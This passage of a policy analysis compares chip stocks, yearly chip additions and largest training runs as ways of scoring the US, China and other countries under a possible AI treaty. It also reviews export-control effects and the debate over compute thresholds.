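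The share physically in the United States was lower. Customs records put it at 72% for the whole period from 2022 to mid-2026. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch's customs data year by year, with 60% to 63% for 2022 to 2024 and about 72% for 2025. These yearly figures imply that about 68% of the world's chips, or nearly 14 million H100e, were in the United States at the end of 2025.

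The difference suggests that American companies owned at least 1.7 million H100e in other countries, about as many as China held, including smuggled chips. Both estimates are uncertain, so the difference could easily be wrong by a million H100e, but Epoch says that the big American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. A treaty that counted chips by location would credit those chips to the host countries, although the American owners could move them or switch them off.

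Other countries are much harder to rank. In the July 2025 census, the European Union had 4% of the listed capacity, and countries outside the EU, the United States and China had 10% combined. Epoch describes Germany, Japan and France, which used to be prominent in scientific supercomputing, as marginal in AI clusters. The customs data leave a combined share of about 18% for all countries other than the United States and China.

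### How the United Arab Emirates came second

Careless use of the census can produce a very different ranking. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with 23.1 million H100e, and China seventh, with 400,000. The list uses Epoch's cluster data, but its figure for the UAE alone exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world. It credits its top ten countries with a total of 79 million H100e, about four times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

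The same list puts the UAE's AI chips at 188,000. To add up to the list's total computing power for the country, each chip would have to be 123 times as fast as an H100, while Nvidia's B200, a leading chip of the following generation, is 2.3 times as fast.

The reason is that Epoch's dataset includes planned clusters as well as working ones. It lists the second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100e, and the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project planned for 2029, at 2.5 million. Together they make up 97% of the UAE's 23.1 million. Epoch's analysts guessed both figures from the planned electricity supply and completion date, and they warn that the guesses are very rough. They entered no number of chips for either project, which explains how the list could show 23.1 million H100e but only 188,000 chips.

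Adding the two entries also counts some capacity twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The list gives the UAE a total of 6,400 megawatts, more than the 5,000 planned for the entire campus.

Plans account for most of the other high rankings:

| Country | Total in the list | From planned clusters | Largest planned entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | At least 36.6 million | A rumoured Meta campus, 20 million |
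| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | At least 22.5 million | Abu Dhabi campus, 20 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | At least 7.1 million | A data centre in Neom, 5.1 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | About 5.1 million | A 3-gigawatt project, 5.1 million |

The Meta campus, which Epoch's dataset marks as unlikely, accounts for half of the American total. China ranks seventh because few of its plans are public, and the Federal Reserve leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for the same reason.

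The UAE's working clusters held far fewer chips than the list suggests. In July 2025, the Federal Reserve counted about 200,000 H100e in working clusters outside the United States, China and the EU, less than 1% of the list's figure for the UAE alone. The UAE may become a major holder if its planned campus opens. Until then, a treaty that used the list would impose heavy obligations on the UAE for chips that nobody has made yet.

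### How many chips the world and the United States add each year

Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers.

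These rates are enough to divide the stock roughly into years. Suppose that additions were level at 1 unit a quarter in 2022, then grew steadily by a factor of 6 over 2023 and by a factor of 2.5 over each following year. The yearly totals are then:

- 2022: 4 units
- 2023: 13.9 units
- 2024: 44 units
- 2025: 110 units

They add up to 172 units. If that total equals 20 million H100e, one unit is about 116,000 H100e, and the world added 12.8 million H100e in 2025. The stock would then have grown 2.8-fold that year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that it tripled.

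Multiplying by the yearly shares that Banyan Hill reports gives a series for the United States:

| Period | World additions, H100e | Share entering the United States | American additions, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 60% to 63% | 1.0 million |
| 2024 | 5.1 million | 60% to 63% | 3.1 to 3.2 million |
| 2025 | 12.8 million | About 72% | 9.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | 12.4 million | 78% | 9.7 million |

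The shares come from an investment newsletter, which is a weak source, but their average over the whole period, weighted by the world additions, is 72%, the same figure that Epoch publishes. The totals in H100e are much less certain than the shares, because they depend on the estimate of 20 million and assume smooth growth. Actual deliveries are uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, about twice what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

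The census does not provide a usable yearly series. It shows the United States adding 174,000 H100e in 2023, 679,000 in 2024 and 487,000 in the first seven months of 2025. For the same periods, it shows China adding 9,000, 298,000 and 10,000. The jumps reflect when analysts could confirm that a cluster existed, not equally large swings in China's purchases, and the census has no Chinese entries for the first six months of 2025.

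### China's purchases after the H20 restrictions

China's yearly additions are the most uncertain, because its buyers have had to change suppliers. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so it designed slower ones within the legal limits, including the H800 and later the H20. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

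In April 2025, the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence for exports of the H20, which put orders on hold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. Nvidia announced in July that it would get licences to resume sales, but in April 2026 Epoch still described official exports as paused. By then, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the faster H200. The Chinese government also required companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed.

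Trade data suggest that buyers rushed to import chips before the licence rule took effect. China and Hong Kong imported $8.8 billion of equipment under the Federal Reserve's three customs codes in February 2025 and $18.7 billion in March, slightly more than the United States imported that month. By July, their imports had fallen to $9.4 billion. The codes cover too many other products to show how much of the increase came from H20s.

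According to IDC, Nvidia's chip shipments to China fell by 44% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips there in the first half of 2025.

| Period | Nvidia chips shipped in China | Huawei chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1 million | 200,000 (made) | Blablová and Rahman |
| First half of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Over 300,000 | IDC |
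| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 | IDC |

The two sources are hard to reconcile. IDC's figure for Nvidia in half of 2025 exceeds the other estimate for all of 2024, and its figure for Huawei is already most of the 400,000 chips Huawei reportedly aimed to make in all of 2025. The rush before April may explain part of Nvidia's figure. IDC may also count cheaper chips that other analysts ignore. It doesn't specify which Nvidia products it includes or whether it counts smuggled ones.

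In IDC's data, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 chips while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of the loss. Other Chinese designers made up the rest, and total AI chip shipments in China rose by about 5%, to 2 million.

Comparing computing power instead of chip counts changes the answer, because the chips differ so much in performance. In 16-bit arithmetic, an Ascend 910B is rated at 38% of an H100 and the newer 910C at 76%. Huawei's 200,000 chips of 2024 equaled about 76,000 H100e. Its 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 equaled about 220,000 H100e if all were 910Bs and 435,000 if all were 910Cs. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, which would reduce the higher figure to about 340,000. All three estimates for 2026 are between 2% and 4% of the computing power the world added in those six months.

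Epoch estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of new computing power, measured by rated speed. But IDC counts about four times as many Nvidia chips as Huawei chips in the first half of that year. Both can be right if the Nvidia chips had much lower rated speeds, as Nvidia designed them to, or if Nvidia's deliveries collapsed in the second half. Huawei probably replaced a larger share of the lost H20s' rated computing power than of their number.

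If China's share was still falling in 2025, its legal additions must have been less than about 5% of that year's new chips, or under 0.7 million H100e. American additions were about 9.2 million. Smuggled chips would raise the Chinese figure, but Epoch's estimate of them covers several years without separating out 2025.

Huawei could not easily close a gap of that size. Its manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced equipment, and fewer than half of the chips it makes reportedly work, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC also made more than 2 million of the main components for Huawei's 910B after the export controls began, apparently because Huawei ordered them through other companies. TSMC stopped the shipments once it discovered this, so Huawei may not get such help again. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as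 Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028, unless it can buy foreign memory.

### Chips sold and chips running

All of these estimates except the census cover delivered chips, many of which were not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it hands chips to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. That company then has to build and deliver the servers, and the owner has to install them. Epoch says installation alone can take weeks or months. It publishes no average for the full delay between sale and operation, but one to two quarters is a reasonable assumption.

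A delay of that length makes a large difference when the stock is growing quickly. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the stock one quarter ago was about 80% of today's (2.5^(−0.25)), and the stock two quarters ago was about 63%. On the yearly figures above, which allow for the faster growth of 2023, 15.6 million of the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 would be running by then if the delay were one quarter, and 12.2 million if it were two.

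The correction is smaller for a country whose purchases have stopped growing. If it has bought the same number of chips every quarter for three years, a delay of one quarter removes a twelfth of its stock, or 8%. Counting delivered chips therefore overstates the United States' working capacity by more than China's, at least for chips that China acquired legally. Ignoring retirements overstates China's capacity by more than the United States'.

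The delay also moves some chips from one year's additions to the next. About a third of the world's 2025 additions, or 4.4 million H100e, came in the last quarter, and a treaty that counted chips from the day they began operating would count most of these in 2026.

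## How far did the three measures diverge between 2023 and 2025, and why?

In 2025, the largest known American training run was 33 times as large as the largest known Chinese one. The American lead in chips was much smaller, between about 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 depending on the source. The chip ratios changed fairly slowly, while the ratio for training runs fell from 63 in 2023 to about 1 in 2024, then rose to 33 in 2025.

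### The ratios year by year

Each entry in this table is the American figure divided by the Chinese one, calculated from published estimates. The two rows with an asterisk also rely on assumptions explained after the table.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | At most 63 | 1.1 (up to 4.9) | 33 (0.3 to 4,300) |
| Stock, from the cluster census | 4.5 in December | 2.6 in December | 5 in March, 3.9 in July |
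| Stock, from customs records and domestic production | No figure | No figure | 7 (2022 to mid-2026) |
| Stock at year's end, from sales data* | At most 6.4 | 6.4 (4.5 to 7.7) | 8.0 (5.1 to 10) |
| Additions, from sales data* | At most 5.6 | 6.5 (4.1 to 8.3) | 8.8 (4.9 to 12) |

The ratio for the 2024 runs rises to 4.9 if one relies only on open Chinese models. In 2025, each estimate could be off by a factor of 31, so their ratio could be off by a factor of about 130 if the errors are independent. The customs row is mostly blank because Epoch AI gives China's share only as a single total for the whole period. The census figure for March 2025 comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the others come from the Federal Reserve.

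No source in the table gives China's additions year by year, but sales data allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI infers that Chinese companies bought the vast majority of Nvidia's export-compliant chips, such as the A800, H800 and H20. Its quarterly sales estimates list these models separately and include Huawei's chips from 2024. The figures for smuggled chips come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

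| China, in H100e | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei chips | 146,000 (Nvidia only) | 324,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | No estimate | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| All additions | At least 146,000 | 483,000 | 1.05 million |
| Stock at year's end | At least 155,000 | 640,000 | 1.7 million |

The 2024 figure is based on the assumption that Huawei sold as much in the fourth quarter as in each of the first three. The legal figure for 2025 is the 1.05 million H100e that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of that year, minus the earlier purchases. The 2023 figures leave out Huawei's chips and any A100s that China bought before the first controls, so the ratios for that year are upper limits.

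The estimate of American additions is world additions multiplied by the American share that Banyan Hill reports for each year. The ranges reflect uncertainty about smuggling and, before 2025, about the American share. They exclude errors in the sales estimates.

The world totals pass a simple check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that additions grew 2.7-fold. Working back from 20 million H100e gives the earlier totals:

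1. End of 2024: 20 million ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 million
2. Additions in 2025: 20 million − 6.7 million = 13.3 million
3. Additions in 2024: 13.3 million ÷ 2.7 ≈ 4.9 million
4. End of 2023: 6.7 million − 4.9 million ≈ 1.7 million

The quarterly sales estimates add up to 1.57 million by the end of 2023, less than 10% below that result. They reach 5.0 million by September 2024, which leaves 1.7 million for the last quarter of the year, a plausible figure after sales of 1.4 million in the third quarter.

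### Which ratios hold up

The United States had several times as many chips as China in both 2024 and 2025, even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch's estimated range. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total, as ChinaTalk does, would still leave the American stock almost five times as large as China's at the end of 2025.

Whether the gap widened is less certain, because the ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap and a different estimate of smuggling could remove most of the change. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, while the figures above imply about a third. With the CNAS median, the ratio for 2024 additions would be close to 9, about the same as in 2025. The ratio for legally acquired chips did rise, from about 9 to 13 for the stock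 and from about 10 to 16 for additions.

The census ratios are too unstable to show a trend. In 2024, the American lead in the Federal Reserve's figures fell from 4.5 to 1.7 by July, rose to 3.1 in November and fell to 2.6 in December. One large cluster can cause changes of this size.

The ratios for training runs are even less reliable. There is about a 12% chance that the largest Chinese run of 2025 was larger than the largest American one, and the near-tie in 2024 depends on an estimate of the Chinese run's size inferred from benchmark scores. The American lead in 2023 is more certain. Even with GPT-4 in place of Gemini, the ratio would be 26, so to match the American run, a Chinese developer would have needed a run 26 times as large as DeepSeek's whose size nobody has estimated.

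Averages over many models are much steadier. On Epoch's trend lines for the largest models, Chinese runs were 12% to 15% the size of those elsewhere at the end of 2024, a ratio of about 7 or 8 to 1. If the gap kept widening at Epoch's estimated rates, it would have reached between 8 to 1 and 14 to 1 by the end of 2025. These ratios compare China with all other countries, not just the United States, but they are close to the chip ratios. Much of the apparent divergence between runs and chips may therefore come from using a single, badly estimated record for each country.

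### How fast each measure grew

The largest known training run grew about 24-fold in compute from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or about 3.9-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a slightly higher rate, 4- to 6-fold a year, for leading language models since 2020.

The comparison with chips is fairer if it starts at the end of 2023, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest training run so far. Grok 4's run was 10 times as large. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 12-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and yearly additions were about 10 times as large in 2025 as in 2023. For the world as a whole, it would have made little difference which measure a treaty tracked.

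The measures may have diverged much more for individual developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the compute available to OpenAI rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's largest training run grew 18-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 if the higher of Epoch's two figures for GPT-4.5 is right, but only threefold if the lower one is.

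### Most chips do other work

A record training run uses very little of a country's total computing capacity. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, all the chips in the United States at the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 hours to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run. China's chips, including smuggled ones, would have needed about 10 days. No company could combine all those chips for one job, but the calculation shows that the size of China's total stock doesn't explain why its record was so far below the American one.

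Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs behind released models, such as testing ideas in small runs, generating training data and training models that they never release. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, of which about $500 million went to final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines whether other companies followed the same pattern, using documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, filed before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

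The documents give each company's research spending on compute but not the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from each model's training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

They assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, then ran 50,000 simulations with different values. They compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting and ending one quarter later, because developers pay for research before releasing the resulting model.

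| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the company's research spending still includes the work on them.

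These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments usually run chips less efficiently than final runs do, since chips sit idle between tests or while engineers fix errors. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and its other research 20%, at the same price per chip-hour, the final runs would account for about 16% of the FLOP, although they received only 9.6% of the spending.

A country that is behind might need fewer experiments because its developers can copy methods that work elsewhere. Its largest run would then be larger relative to its chips. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

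Developers also use their chips to serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. If final training runs still made up a tenth of research spending, they made up about 5% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

Even the leading developers together use only part of the world's chips. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are:

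- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- xAI: 0.62 million

These add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running by then. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half.

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives it from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from the company's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because Epoch has to guess how their parent companies divide their chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Google and Meta also use many chips to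 choose which posts and advertisements people see.

If the other four developers resemble OpenAI, and the five together use about 40% of the world's working chips, multiplying these shares puts their final training runs at only roughly 2% of the world's AI compute. The measures are therefore only loosely connected. A developer could double its largest run with hardly any effect on the national chip stock, and a country could double its stock by building data centres for advertising, without training a larger model.

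How large a training run a country can carry out also depends on how its chips are spread out. At the end of 2025, the largest American site on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had 470,000 H100e. The largest Chinese site on the list, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, had 66,000. Under the same assumptions as before, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 36 days at the American site and 253 days at the Chinese one. Chinese developers could combine several sites, but Blablová and Rahman point out that China's domestic chips are scattered among many developers and often defective, which makes very large runs harder.

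### Why GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. If Epoch's higher estimate is right, GPT-4.5 took almost six times as much compute to train as GPT-5. A shortage of chips can't explain the difference, because the 386,000 H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2024 could have trained GPT-5 in about six days at 35% utilisation.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort from pre-training to post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, and each attempt uses more compute on a larger model. A developer that gets more improvement from reinforcement learning than from a bigger base model can therefore choose a smaller base model and do more reinforcement learning on it. Total training compute falls if pre-training compute drops by more than post-training compute rises.

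Both estimates are uncertain, and Epoch's lower figure for GPT-4.5 would make the two runs about equal. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, so even if its largest run stayed the same size, its chip stock grew much faster. This divergence may be temporary. If developers keep expanding post-training, it will eventually use as much compute as they saved on pre-training, and total training compute will rise again.

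### Export controls affected additions first

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same rated speeds as the A100 and H100. New rules in October 2023 stopped sales of those chips too, and Nvidia introduced the much slower H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimates for the three Nvidia models show the effect clearly. The last two columns compare them with all of Nvidia's AI chip sales, measured in H100e.

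| Quarter | Chips sold | H100e | Share of Nvidia's sales in the quarter | Share of Nvidia's sales since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 85,000 | 66,000 | 19% | 14% |
| Q4 2023 | 29,000 | 23,000 | 5% | 11% |
| Q1 2024 | 139,000 | 21,000 | 4% | 9% |
| Q3 2024 | 274,000 | 41,000 | 5% | 7% |

China's share of new chips fell by almost 75% in one quarter, while its share of all chips sold since 2022 fell by about 20%. The cumulative share kept falling for at least another three quarters, after the quarterly share had levelled off. Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch spread some sales across calendar quarters, and the real drop in the quarterly share may have been sharper.

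Counting chips without adjusting for their speed would have hidden the effect. Nvidia sold almost five times as many of these chips in the first quarter of 2024 as in the last quarter of 2023, but the chips sold in 2024 had slightly less total computing power. The three models added about 145,000 H100e to China's computing power in each of 2023 and 2024, while the world's yearly additions roughly quadrupled.

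The licence rule of April 2025 had a similar effect on legal purchases. Epoch AI estimates that China imported H20s equivalent to 220,000 H100s (H100e) before the rule took effect. About 144,000 of these H100e were sold in 2024, which leaves about 76,000 for early 2025. The rule stopped further legal imports, but smugglers brought in an estimated 480,000 H100e in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. About half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which China couldn't buy legally. So China's total additions still roughly doubled in 2025, while American additions nearly tripled.

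A government that relied on official sales figures would overestimate how much the controls had cut China's chip additions. Each new restriction would increase the error by giving buyers more reason to smuggle.

Of the three measures, the largest training run responds last to export controls, if at all, because developers can use chips they bought years earlier. The largest Chinese run grew about tenfold in 2024, the year after the second round of controls, even counting only open models. It appeared to shrink in 2025. The controls may have contributed to that, but the missing and uncertain estimates for Chinese models are enough to explain the apparent decline.

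### Who would gain or lose

If a treaty divided a fixed burden between the United States and China in proportion to their scores, China would bear the shares shown in the following table. These are again calculated from the ratios above, with smuggled chips included.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | At least 2% | 49% | 3% |
| Stock at year's end | At least 14% | 14% | 11% |
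| Additions | At least 15% | 13% | 10% |

On the 2025 figures, China would have the lightest duties under the training-run measure and the United States would have the heaviest. A year earlier, the same measure would have given China almost half the duties, so neither government could safely choose it based on one year's result. Both could plan much more easily around installed chips or yearly chip additions.

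A rule that counted only legal chips would benefit China by cutting its 2025 share to about 7% under the stock measure and 6% under the additions measure. But the rule would reward smuggling, and the US government would be very unlikely to accept lighter obligations for chips that reached China in violation of US export controls.

American export policy would also affect China's duties. Under the additions measure, a new ban on sales to China would reduce China's share within a year and increase the American share, even if neither country's existing chips changed. Letting Nvidia sell the H200 freely would have the opposite effect. The stock measure would shift the same way in each case, but more slowly.

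The three measures could diverge more for smaller countries. France's largest known run in 2024 was 55% as large as the American one, so the training-run measure would have given France heavy duties, although it has few AI chips. The reverse could happen in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya data centre there grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 by January 2026. If chips were counted by location, that site alone would have given Malaysia about a quarter as many additions as China, even if no Malaysian developer had trained a model on it.

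## Does the largest training run track dangerous capability?

The largest training run gives the least stable comparison of the three measures, but the argument for using it is the best developed. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A since-rescinded US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Researchers disagree about whether such thresholds make sense. Their arguments are mostly about single models, but they also apply to a treaty that scores each state by its largest model.

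### Why compute might predict danger

Heim and Koessler link compute to danger in three steps:

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is the error it makes when it predicts data. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.
2. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.
3. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. People also rely on them more, so their failures cost more.

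Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer must plan a large run in advance because of its cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, assuming optimistic chip rental prices. A government can therefore learn the size of a run before it starts and require strong security during training, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Cutting compute to avoid a rule also has consequences, because a developer that halves its compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model.

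Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. If so, regulators need a measure that works before they know what to test for.

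Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates only imperfectly with a model's capability, and capability with risk. Some models have become worse at certain tasks as they grew, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Capability is even more loosely related to risk, which also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to cause harm, and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model passes the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine most of the safety measures. The EU already uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although having many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

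*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives compute a similar role. It sorts AI systems into tiers by several criteria and gives each system the highest tier that any criterion indicates. A large training run can therefore raise a system's tier, but a system that tests show to be dangerous stays in a high tier even if its training run was small.

A treaty that made duties proportional to compute would need a much stronger relationship between compute and danger than a filter does. A filter works as long as nearly all dangerous models are above the threshold, even if many harmless ones are too. Proportional duties make sense only if a run twice as large adds about twice as much danger, and Heim and Koessler never claim that it does. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4's training run was 7.6 times as large as GPT-5's, but few people, if any, think Grok 4 is 7.6 times as dangerous.

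### The critics and the replies

Hooker (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, at the time. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, because developers can make up for less compute with cleaner data, better training methods and more computation when the model answers.

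Her examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare model size, not training compute. Under the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, Llama-3 8B would have used as much compute as Falcon 180B if it had trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. The examples do show that a treaty shouldn't use parameter count as its measure.

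Hooker's objection about prediction is harder to answer, because researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear at which scale. She adds that neither the EU nor the US government justified its choice of threshold. She recommends a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures. She also notes that models far below both thresholds already produce toxic text and leak private data, but this matters less to a treaty on catastrophic risk.

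Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws heavily on Hooker's essay, and the company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models. The paper compares compute with measures that other fields use successfully, such as low birth weight in medicine and the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. Compute lacks the direct, well-documented link to harm that those measures have, partly because two equally capable models can differ in their safeguards, training data and use.

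Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay oversimplifies the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the existing rules. Those rules mostly require reports and tests, which is what a first filter should trigger. Heim and Koessler agree that better methods reduce the compute a developer needs for a given capability, but they expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, and they disagree mainly about whether it is good enough to decide which models to examine first.

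A later objection is that some models give better answers if they can use more compute while working on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could therefore become as powerful as one above it. But someone who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times its usual compute for answering might not be able to use most of it well. A threshold that included the compute used for answering would depend on how people use a model, which regulators can't know when it finishes training.

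### What experts think

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 experts for their views in September and October 2024. The 166 who took part rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
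| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Among the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most on whether some thresholds should use training compute. Part of the division over compute was between private-sector experts, who rated the statement about further scrutiny −0.17 on average, and the others, who rated it 0.79. The lower private-sector rating could reflect technical experience, a wish to avoid regulation, or both.

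The surveyed experts preferred capability thresholds but thought existing tests made them hard to apply. Most of all, they wanted a threshold that outsiders could verify, which is a strength of compute thresholds. The survey did not ask about scoring countries, and it closed three months before DeepSeek released R1, the critics' best-known example of a capable model from a small training run.

### Compute and capability scores since 2023

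The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for twelve models whose training compute Epoch has estimated, with uncertainty ranges where Epoch publishes them.

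| Model | Country | Released | Training compute, FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 (118.6 to 130.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 (speculative) | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 (136.9 to 141.2) |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 (135.4 to 140.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 (139.0 to 143.7) |
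| Qwen3-235B | China | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.4 (134.2 to 141.3) |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 (145.1 to 149.4) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 (141.9 to 148.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 (135.2 to 143.1) |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 145.3 (139.8 to 153.2) |
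| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 (142.8 to 147.0) |

Training compute is a poor predictor of which of these models is better. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, came out a month later and scored slightly lower. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much as the July version of Qwen3-235B and scored 2.2 points higher, about as much as OpenAI's models improved in two or three months. GPT-5 used 13% as much compute as Grok 4 and scored higher.

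Among the ten models from 2025, release date predicts a model's ECI score better than training compute does. The correlation with ECI is about 0.65 for release date and about 0.3 for the logarithm of training compute, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

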